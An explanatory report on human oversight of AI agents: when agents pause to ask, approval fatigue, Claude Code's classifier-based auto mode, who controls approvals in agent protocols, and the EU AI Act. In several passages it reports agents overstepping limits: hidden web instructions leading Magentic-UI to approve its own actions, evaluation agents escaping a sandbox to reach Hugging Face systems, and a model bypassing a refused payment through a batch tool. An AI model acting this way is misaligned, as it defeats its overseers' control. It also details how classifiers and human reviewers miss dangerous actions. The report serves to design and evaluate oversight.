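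In a separate test, the researchers let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent can't ask every question at the start, because some gaps appear only during the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five pieces of information in each of 300 coding and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

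The accounting agent should therefore ask what "deal with this month's invoices" covers before it opens the first invoice, and ask about a duplicate invoice when it finds one. It should ask for approval of a payment just before the transfer, when the payee and amount are final.

### Morae: pausing for a choice

Sometimes several results would satisfy the request and only the user can say which is best, so there is no error to find. In *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a blind participant asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water. It picked one of several equally cheap products without mentioning the other flavours or their ratings. Interviews with four blind and low-vision users showed that in 95% of such cases they hadn't realised there was a choice, so a stop button wouldn't have helped them.

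Morae is a browser agent designed to pause at these points. At each step, its language model writes and answers questions about the task, such as whether several products fit the request or whether the user has left out a date. The agent first takes actions that narrow the choice, such as sorting by price. If the request is still ambiguous and the agent has gathered enough detail, it pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader.

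The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. A pause counted as correct only if it came at the exact step human annotators had marked. They compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator, a commercial browser agent, and with three simpler ways of prompting the same model to pause.

| | Morae | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks that needed a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
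| Success on tasks that needed no pause | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Overall success | 55.2% | 53.1% |
| Share of pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Share of needed pauses that it made | 69.8% | 59.1% |

About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or too early, and it missed about three in ten of the pauses it should have made. It did better than Operator overall only because half the tasks needed a pause. Operator would have done better on a set where few tasks did.

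Ten other blind and low-vision people then used both agents, along with TaxyAI, the agent Morae builds on. Judged on time alone, Morae did worst, with tasks taking an average of 129 seconds, compared with 87 with Operator and 56 with TaxyAI. But participants made more choices that matched their preferences with Morae, and all ten preferred it.

### Magentic-UI: a plan first, then guards

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that involves the user both before and during the work. The agent writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan, accept it or ask for a new one, and the agent doesn't start until the user accepts. In the invoice example, the user could add "take the agreed discount off Acme's invoice" before the agent has proposed any payment.

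While the agent works, a guard checks every action before it runs. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user has to approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, while those that never are, such as scrolling, go ahead without approval. Clicking a button is labelled maybe, because it could open a menu or place an order, and a separate language model judges whether such actions need approval. The agent also needs approval to visit any website outside a list that the user can set.

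To measure the value of asking, the researchers had language models play the user on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with one that had a human-written plan for each task. It asked the first user for help in only 4.3% of tasks and the second in 10%. Some of the improvement may have come from other help, because the simulated users also gave feedback on the agent's plans and supplied an answer whenever it had none. The user with the written plans supplied an answer in 18% of tasks.

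Twelve real people also tried the system, and they disagreed about how often it should ask. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve an item before it went into the shopping cart, while two preferred more approvals than strictly needed. Participants generally wanted to approve payments. Four asked for an option besides approving and refusing, which an "approve with edits" button would partly provide.

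### Putting a limit on questions

An operator could cap the number of questions an agent asks. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, again with simulated users. Each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it. When human annotators compared pairs of conversations, they found the one with the higher total more effortful 75% of the time, even when both contained the same number of questions.

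Limiting agents to between one and three questions per task cut the attention required of users by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of their original task score. Having the model check each proposed question against the user's earlier answers cut the attention required by another 13%, with little effect on the score. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions, per unit of user attention, as any other model.

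The limit didn't apply to confirmations that the company's rules required. Without that exemption, an agent that had used up its questions on formatting could send a payment without asking.

### Three kinds of trigger

In practice, most agents stop because of a fixed list of risky tools, a rule about a call's arguments, or the language model's own judgement. Each would treat the accounting agent's work differently:

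| Trigger | When it asks about a payment | What it misses | When it asks needlessly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of tools | Before every `transfer_funds` call | Harm done through a tool that isn't on the list | Before a routine $5 payment |
| Rule on arguments | When the amount is above $1,000 | The $500 payment that should be $450 | Before the usual $2,000 rent |
| Model's judgement | When the payment seems doubtful | Anything the model doesn't recognise as doubtful | When the answer is already in the conversation |

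A list of tools that require approval is the easiest trigger to understand and test. It works well when each tool does one thing, but badly for a browser's "click" tool, which can open a menu or place an order. It can also miss indirect routes to harm. If payments require approval but changes to a supplier's bank details don't, the user may approve a payment of the right amount to the wrong account.

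If the list contains only irreversible actions, the agent may not interrupt people very often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public interface were irreversible. Nearly half of all the tool calls came from software engineering, though, so an accounting agent would probably make a higher share of irreversible calls.

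A rule that checks a tool call's arguments can let small payments through and stop large ones. The `when` test in LangChain's approval middleware and Magentic-UI's list of permitted websites are both rules of this kind. But the rule can use only the information its developer gives it, so it can't detect the discount if it appears only in the conversation. An agent could also stay under the limit by splitting a $1,500 payment into three payments of $500. The operator could catch split payments with a rule on each supplier's daily total.

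Of the three, only the model's judgement can account for something nobody planned for. If the user mentioned the discount earlier, the model could notice that $500 doesn't match and ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reasons to interrupt, including low confidence about what the user wants and actions the agent hasn't taken before in that context. An operator would struggle to write either as a fixed rule.

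But models often fail to recognise when information is missing. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the coding tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, and the researchers showed that training can improve this skill. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its uncertainty, but warned that the agent might not be stopping at the right moments.

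Attackers can also manipulate the model's judgement. When Mozannar and colleagues switched off Magentic-UI's protections, instructions hidden in a web page led the agent to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. None of their 24 test attacks worked with the protections on.

The safest arrangement is to let the model add questions but never remove a required one. The accounting agent's operator could require approval for every payment above $100 and every change to a supplier's bank details, and enforce both rules in ordinary code. The model could still ask about a $60 payment that looked like a duplicate, but it couldn't skip approval for Acme's $500 invoice, even if the payment looked routine.

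## Do people catch bad actions when asked to approve them?

People miss a lot of bad actions when asked to approve them. How many they miss depends on what the screen shows them and how many prompts they have already answered. If the accounting agent asks "Pay Acme Ltd $500?" and the user clicks "approve" without reading the amount, the pause has achieved nothing. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, and some comes from a few smaller studies of everyday tasks.

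### What an approval rate can show

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes these figures as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

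Careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous. One user reads every prompt, while another refuses 30 at random:

| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous commands refused | 20 of 20 | About 1 of 20 |
| Safe but unwanted commands refused | 10 of 980 | About 29 of 980 |
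| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

We can't tell these two users apart without knowing which commands were dangerous. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because Claude Code's proposals may have improved, and the people who still answered prompts by hand in August may not have been typical.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but they may have rejected some safe plans because they preferred another approach.

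The settings people choose are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval.

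### The test with 1,053 dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Refusing it counted as a catch. Only the text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

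The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, which uses a language model as a classifier to review actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which we can work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
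| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic doesn't report how often either reviewer blocked safe commands. This is the biggest gap in these results, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The closest figure is from March, when an earlier version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. If the classifier's rate were similar here, its lead would be real and very large.

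The setting may also have affected the human score. The testers were not risking their own files, which could have made them careless, although knowing they were being watched should have made them more careful. For the classifier, a clearly dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task is probably easier to spot than a mistake the agent makes while trying to help. In March, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It could easily make this mistake with our invoice, since "pay Acme's invoice" looks like consent to pay $500.

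### Auto mode changes who answers the prompt

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. In the words of Anthropic's *Permission modes*, "a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of you". An action goes through these stages:

1. Fixed rules come first. A rule that denies an action still blocks it, and a rule that explicitly requires a question still produces one. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules broad enough to let any code run.
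2. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without the classifier.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews whatever the first one flags.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job.
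5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user interface, it stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier, and keeps instructions hidden in a file from reaching it directly. However, the classifier also misses relevant context. If Acme's discount appeared only in an email the agent had opened, the classifier couldn't take it into account.

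Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026 (parts of the announcement also list Ultra). It stayed optional at first for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider. Anyone who had already chosen another default could keep it. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while non-interactive runs and Anthropic's Agent SDK still started in manual mode.

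### The case for auto mode, and the doubts

Anthropic's other evidence also favours auto mode, but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by a model.

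Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with malicious instructions hidden in content they read. None succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the low success rate is mostly due to the models themselves.

Independent tests have found that auto mode does much worse under some conditions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it requests that were deliberately vague about which files or systems the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Of the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. These results are from April, and Anthropic has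 since given the classifier more context.

Some harm isn't visible in the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, hid code in tools that the user had asked the agent to run, and this code deleted or overwrote files. Auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier, allowed harm in 62.7% of these tasks. A person who saw only the command couldn't have seen the hidden code either.

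Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it allowed 11% of dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation. A malicious software package could look like a normal step in running a project's tests. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, raise the related concern that commercial agents offer AI review as the only alternative to constant prompts, and users can't always control it.

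Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs, since it sells the models that do the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This commercial interest is a good reason to want the rate of false blocks, which is missing, but not a reason to dismiss the safety data.

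Even satisfied customers make some decisions themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Paying a supplier seems to call for the same review.

People who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, summarises earlier Anthropic research in which experienced users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Interrupting works for code that a developer can restore, but it is much less useful for a transfer that the bank has already accepted.

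### Do people get used to approving?

Habituation means responding less to something because it keeps happening. Researchers studied it in security warnings long before AI agents existed. In their 2010 field experiment *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs by reflex when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. An approval prompt that looks the same for a $5 payment and a $5,000 one makes the same reflex more likely.

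The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is the most direct evidence of habituation to an agent's prompts. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found slower habituation in code review. They studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on the code fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise.

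Reviewers may have commented less because the agents got better. The researchers argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the code would have kept inspecting it as closely, so they take the drop in comments as a sign of habituation. I don't find this very convincing, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The study didn't directly measure code quality, which it would need to do to settle the question.

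### What may help people review better

Of the four commonly suggested improvements, researchers have tested only some, and not always on people:

| Change | Has anyone tested whether people catch more? |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer prompts | Yes, in short sessions, with no improvement |
| Whole plans instead of single commands | No, though people reject plans far more often |
| Clear differences between old and new | Only with a language model as the reviewer |
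| Editable arguments | Not in any of the experiments described here |

The most promising result comes from a fifth change, showing more about the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to ours. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is right and the filename looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows.

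In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
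| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the user learns from that statement that the attachment came from raw rows and would go to the auditor. Adding information lowered the figure from 55% to 32.5%. It fell further to 24.2% when the information was better organised, but this second drop could be due to chance because only 20 people used each screen.

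Even with the most basic screen, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's test. But their only task was to review requests, and half of them were unsafe. A user who sees one wrong payment among hundreds of correct ones will probably do worse.

Fuller screens also take longer to read. The last screen took 17 seconds longer than the first, which would add up to 28 minutes a day at 100 prompts a day. Operators can realistically show this much information only if they ask for approval less often.

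Asking people for approval less often doesn't seem to be enough on its own. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Who decided what to ask | Average number of prompts | Extra actions approved when asked | Extra actions blocked overall |
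| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody: every action needed approval | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The participant, with four rules set in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The model referred all seven extra actions to the participants, who still approved nearly half. The people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, rather than "allow" or "never", and then approved most of the actions they were asked about.

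Not every approval was a mistake. In the group that reviewed everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of the help. The study doesn't show why the rule-writers approved so much, and some of them were assigned to that group without randomisation. Nobody answered more than 18 prompts, so the study didn't test the kind of fatigue that Anthropic found after 50 prompts.

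Approving a whole plan would cut the number of prompts and give the user more context for each decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts plans and previews of changes among the most informative things a prompt can show, but finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. A sensible step in a plan, such as "pay Acme's invoice", could still lead to a payment of the wrong amount, so the user would still need to see the amount before the transfer.

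The evidence for showing differences comes from Wu and colleagues, who ran each command in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the workspace) and gave a language model a report of what had changed. The model wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands with the report, compared with 62% without it. Leaving out the before-and-after text raised the share of tasks that ended in harm from 7.8% to 13.7%. People might benefit in the same way, but the experiment didn't test them. An agent also can't try out a bank transfer in a sandbox unless the bank offers a test mode. For Acme, the useful comparison would be between the $500 on the invoice and the $450 the user had agreed, if the software had a record of both.

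In the experiments by Anthropic, Hossain and Yan, people could only approve or refuse. Letting people edit the amount makes it easier to fix a mistake they have noticed, but whether it helps them notice one is unknown. They might read the number more carefully because they can change it, or leave it alone because it is already filled in. A researcher could test this by planting wrong amounts among routine payments and giving half the participants an edit box. The study would need to count the correct amounts that people made wrong as well as the wrong ones they fixed.

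## Who decides when a run pauses, who may answer and what the answer does?

Control over an agent consists of several separate decisions, most of which the user doesn't make. Even a user who reads every approval request carefully can lose control of a payment, because the agent may pay without requesting approval, somebody else may answer the request first, or the software may ignore the answer.

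### Seven decisions

The table shows who makes each decision by default and why. The rules come from LangChain's guide to interrupts, AG-UI's documentation and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. The "remote operator" is the company that runs the remote agent, such as the payments company.

| Decision | LangGraph | AG-UI | A2A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a pause happens | Operator: the run pauses where the developer's code calls `interrupt()` | Operator: an agent that stops to ask must end its run with an interrupt, but no rule makes it ask | Remote operator: its agent moves the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` or `AUTH_REQUIRED` |
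| What the user sees | Operator and host: the code supplies any JSON value, and the host displays it | Host: it must display even unfamiliar kinds of question | Each client in the chain: the remote agent must explain what authorization it needs, but clients can reword this |
| Which answers are possible | Operator: any JSON value, unless the developer sets a typed schema | Operator: the schema describes the answer, but checking it is optional | Remote operator: free text, unless an extension adds a form |
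| Who may answer | Operator: LangGraph itself needs only the thread ID | Operator: the protocol needs only matching thread and question IDs | Remote operator: it must check every request, under rules it sets itself |
| Whether the answer binds the agent | Operator: the developer's code interprets the answer | Operator: a refusal is only data in the payload | Remote operator: the core protocol doesn't define what an authorization covers |
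| Who keeps the paused run | Operator: the checkpointer saves it | Operator or host: the agent must send the host what it needs to resume, and checkpoints are optional | Remote operator: the task stays on its server |
| Who can turn the prompts off | Operator, by removing the call | Operator, by removing the interrupt, or a host that answers automatically | Remote operator, by changing its rules, or a client that answers by itself |

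No entry lists the user as the decision-maker. An operator can let users make some of these decisions, such as setting their own payment limit, but none of the three systems requires this. The LangGraph framework also determines very little, because it pauses, saves and resumes runs according to the developer's code.

The server can receive answers that the screen doesn't offer. In an example from TanStack's *Generic Interrupts*, a customer picks one of three refund reasons from a dropdown, and the browser checks the choice against a schema. But the library sends whatever value the browser's code gives it, so TanStack tells developers to check the answer again on the server if they need to trust it. A modified browser could send the accounting agent an amount of $4,500 even if the form allowed amounts only up to $500.

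### Does a refusal stop the payment?

Suppose the user refuses the $500 transfer to Acme. The operator could have built the approval in one of three ways:

1. A separate payment service has the company's only login to the bank. It pays only if it finds an approval for that payment in a database.
2. The `transfer_funds` tool asks the user, and the tool's own code reads the answer.
3. The model's prompt includes the sentence "Always ask the user before making a transfer", and the tool pays whenever the model calls it.

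The payment service's check could be very short:

```python
def pay(action_id, payee, amount):
    if not approvals.covers(action_id, payee, amount):
        raise PermissionError("Nobody has approved this payment")
    return bank.transfer(payee, amount, reference=action_id)
```

Here `approvals.covers` returns true only if an authorised person has approved exactly that payee and amount. The approval page writes the record, and the agent has no permission to change it. The function returns false after a refusal, a closed question, a lost message or no answer, because in each case there is no approval to find, so the code never has to interpret a refusal. The check also protects edits, because a call for $500 fails if the user approved $450.

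With the second design, the result depends on how the tool's code handles an answer it doesn't expect. The sample email tool in LangChain's guide sends the message only if the answer's `action` field is exactly "approve", and treats everything else as a cancellation. The guide's sample approval node is riskier because it only tests `if is_approved`. This works for a plain true or false, but it would treat AG-UI's `{"approved": false}` as an approval. The email tool's approach is much better for payments, since a misspelt approval causes only a delay.

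Even a well-written tool controls only its own calls. If the operator has also given the agent a `pay_batch` tool without a check, the model could respond to the refusal by putting Acme's invoice in a batch. The user asked it to pay the invoice, and `pay_batch` is an obvious way to do that.

In the third design, the model decides whether to ask and whether to respect the answer. It will probably ask, and respect the answer, most of the time. But a refusal is only text in the conversation, alongside the original request to pay and anything an attacker has hidden in the invoice.

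| After the user refuses | Payment service | Tool's own check | Sentence in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The refusal arrives in the expected format | No payment | No payment | The model usually obeys |
| The refusal uses an unexpected field name | No payment | Depends on the tool's code | The model probably understands it |
| The model tries `pay_batch` | No payment | $500 goes out | $500 goes out |
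| Hidden text in the invoice tells the model to pay | No payment | The tool asks again | $500 may go out |

Only the payment service makes the refusal binding, and only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. AGNTCY describes a recent OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents had the legitimate goal of solving a security benchmark. They escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, then reached production systems at the AI company Hugging Face while looking for anything that would help. A sandbox is also a check in code, and these agents got past it, so the operator should run the payment service on a separate system and keep the bank login where the agent can't read it.

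LangGraph's interrupts and AG-UI's messages can still carry the question and the decision, while the payment service enforces the decision. The A2A working draft that AGNTCY quotes similarly leaves the authorization check to the implementation. An implementation that requires authorization for particular operations must define how it identifies each one and how it checks the authorization "before the operation is performed".

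### Who gave the answer?

A binding approval is only useful if it comes from the right person. LangGraph uses the thread ID to find the saved run, and AG-UI adds an ID for the question, but neither ID identifies the person answering. If the server checks nothing else, anyone who knows the IDs can approve the payment.

Thread IDs are often easy to find or guess. They can appear in web addresses, logs and error reports, and developers like readable ones. LangChain's examples include `approval-123`, and TanStack's include `order-7`. An employee who sees `invoices-7` in the accounting application could guess that `invoices-8` exists. A long random ID would prevent guessing, but everyone who had worked on the thread would still have it, perhaps including former employees.

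The server should therefore identify the person from their sign-in session, and never from a name inside the answer. Before accepting an approval for Acme's invoice, it could check that:

- the person belongs to the company that owns the thread
- their role allows them to approve payments of this size
- they aren't the person who submitted the invoice, if the company separates those jobs

It should then save their identity with the payee, amount and time.

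A2A requires more access control than LangGraph or AG-UI. The remote agent must authenticate every request and check the caller's permission for every operation, including reading or cancelling a task. It should also return the same error for a task that doesn't exist and one the caller may not see, so that callers can't discover tasks by guessing IDs. The remote agent's operator chooses whether permission depends on the user, role, project or organisation.

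But the caller is usually a program. If the accounting agent uses one login for all its users, the payments company can't tell whether the finance manager or an intern gave the approval.

MCP has a similar gap, according to Mindgard, an AI security company. The proposal for MCP's tasks included a sentence requiring servers to check the caller's permission on each task-related request, but the specification published in July 2026 omits it. A notice on the proposal now directs developers to the specification for the current rules. A developer who follows the specification alone might therefore build a server that accepts an answer from anyone with the task ID.

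### What could a signature on the answer prove?

AG-UI's documentation suggests that the `metadata` sent with an answer could include "a signature proving the human decision was not tampered with". A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can create, but that others can check. A valid one proves that somebody used the key to sign exactly this data. What it proves about a human decision depends on where the key is:

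| Where the key is | What a valid signature shows | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the host's server | Nobody changed the answer after the host signed it | The host may have answered without asking anyone |
| On the user's phone, behind a fingerprint or PIN | Somebody who could unlock the phone confirmed the signature | The screen may have shown a different amount |

Neither signature shows that the person read the amount. The phone's signature is still much better evidence, because a faulty or dishonest host can't produce it on its own.

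The signature should also cover the thread, the question, the payee, the amount and a deadline. If the phone signs only `{"approved": true}`, somebody could copy the signature onto another payment and it would still be valid. AG-UI doesn't define a format for this, and because `metadata` is separate from the payload, a developer could easily sign the wrong one. The agent's side has to check the signature and reject answers without one, or an attacker could leave it out.

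AGNTCY has published an example of a more complete record, though its software doesn't issue these records yet. The example lists the person (`alex@example.com`), the two agents acting for them, the A2A task, the permitted action and an expiry time. It also identifies a key that the agent using the record must hold, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. For the invoice, such a record could allow the accounting agent and the payment agent to pay Acme $450 under `task-31` until 5 p.m.

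Even this record couldn't enforce the user's reasons because, as AGNTCY points out, no server can check a call against free-form prose. The record could limit the payment to $450, but couldn't make it depend on the discount still being valid.

### What administrators can set

In a company, the person who sets the rules is often an administrator who never uses the agent. AGNTCY's identity software lets administrators write rules for each agent that refer to its tools by name, such as `gmail_find_email`. Each rule allows or denies a list of tools and can have a "Needs Approval" flag. The software checks the rules every time the agent makes a call, so a flag added to the rule for `transfer_funds` could apply to the next payment, even if the agent hasn't renewed its credentials.

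The rule is outside the agent's code, so neither the user's messages nor the model's output can remove it, which is an advantage over an instruction in the prompt. However, as AGNTCY describes them, the rules specify tools but not amounts, so a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment would be treated the same.

The approval request also seems to show too little for approving payments. It shows the calling agent, the service it is calling and the tool, but AGNTCY doesn't mention the arguments. An approver who saw only "accounting agent, bank, `transfer_funds`" couldn't tell that the amount should be $450. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved more of the unsafe requests when they saw less about them.

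Administrators and users may also want different settings. Suppose the user doesn't want questions about payments under $100, but the administrator requires approval for every transfer. It is safest to apply the stricter setting, so that either of them can add a question but neither can remove the other's. Claude Code's auto mode works partly like this, since it still asks the user when a rule explicitly requires it. The drawback is that users get more prompts as strict settings accumulate.

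### Should control belong to the host, the framework or the operator?

Few of the people who build these systems argue openly about who should have control, but their designs favour different answers.

The case for letting the host decide is that the user deals with it directly and may have chosen it. The host can show a tool call's actual arguments beside the agent's message. It can also treat all agents alike, so a user with several agents only has to learn one way to refuse. AG-UI comes closest to this position, since it relies on the application to get the user's consent and to judge whether a question has expired. But the host can't block a payment that runs on someone else's server, and AG-UI's September draft leaves the effect of an abandoned question to the agent's side, calling it "the producer's business".

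If the software that makes the payment can ignore the user's answer, the check has to be in that software. This is the case for putting it in the framework, and LangChain's guide fits this view, since it places the question in the agent's code. But the argument is for checking where the action happens, which may be outside the framework, as with Khan's gate for cancelled runs.

An operator has a different claim, because it must answer to the bank, the auditors and perhaps a court when money goes missing. In the accounting example, the money belongs to the company, and an employee who could switch off approvals could also bypass its fraud protections. A2A leaves authorization rules to whoever runs each agent, and AGNTCY's software lets administrators set them. Neither project explicitly justifies this by the operator's responsibility, but both designs are consistent with that reasoning.

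This argument is weaker for consumer products. A shopping app's operator may earn more if customers confirm fewer purchases, while the customers pay for the mistakes. TanStack tells application developers that they "own both ends" of a custom question, the code that sends it and the code that handles the answer. That is convenient when the company and the user want the same thing, but it gives the user no independent protection when their interests differ.

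The three positions are easier to reconcile if no single party has to make all seven decisions. The host is best placed to show the question and the payment service to enforce the answer. The operator should be able to set minimum rules when its own money is being spent. It is harder to agree on who may turn prompts off. A company has good reason to stop its employees from doing so, but consumers spending their own money have a strong claim to choose more prompts or fewer.

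### What does Article 14 require?

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act divides the operator's responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the law, high-risk systems must have a design that lets people oversee them effectively. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

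- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state"

A stop button that only closes the connection wouldn't meet the last requirement, because the agent could keep working. For an agent that makes payments, a safe state should also require the software to have recorded whether the bank accepted the transfer.

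The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Neither article gives users the right to pause or stop the system unless the deployer assigns them to oversee it.

The Act specifies how many people must confirm a result in only one case. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control. An operator building this on LangGraph would need to collect two answers and check that they came from different people, because a single `interrupt()` call returns one answer and doesn't identify who gave it.

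The Act's introductory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. Unlike a check in code, an instruction in the prompt to get approval doesn't fit that description, because the model can ignore it. The introductory text helps to interpret the law but doesn't create duties.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

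Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider could therefore sell an agent without a proper stop procedure in November 2027, and the agent could stay in use under the old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Article 14 would probably never apply to the accounting agent, because paying suppliers isn't one of the uses listed in Annex III. It probably would apply if the same company used an agent to screen job applicants.
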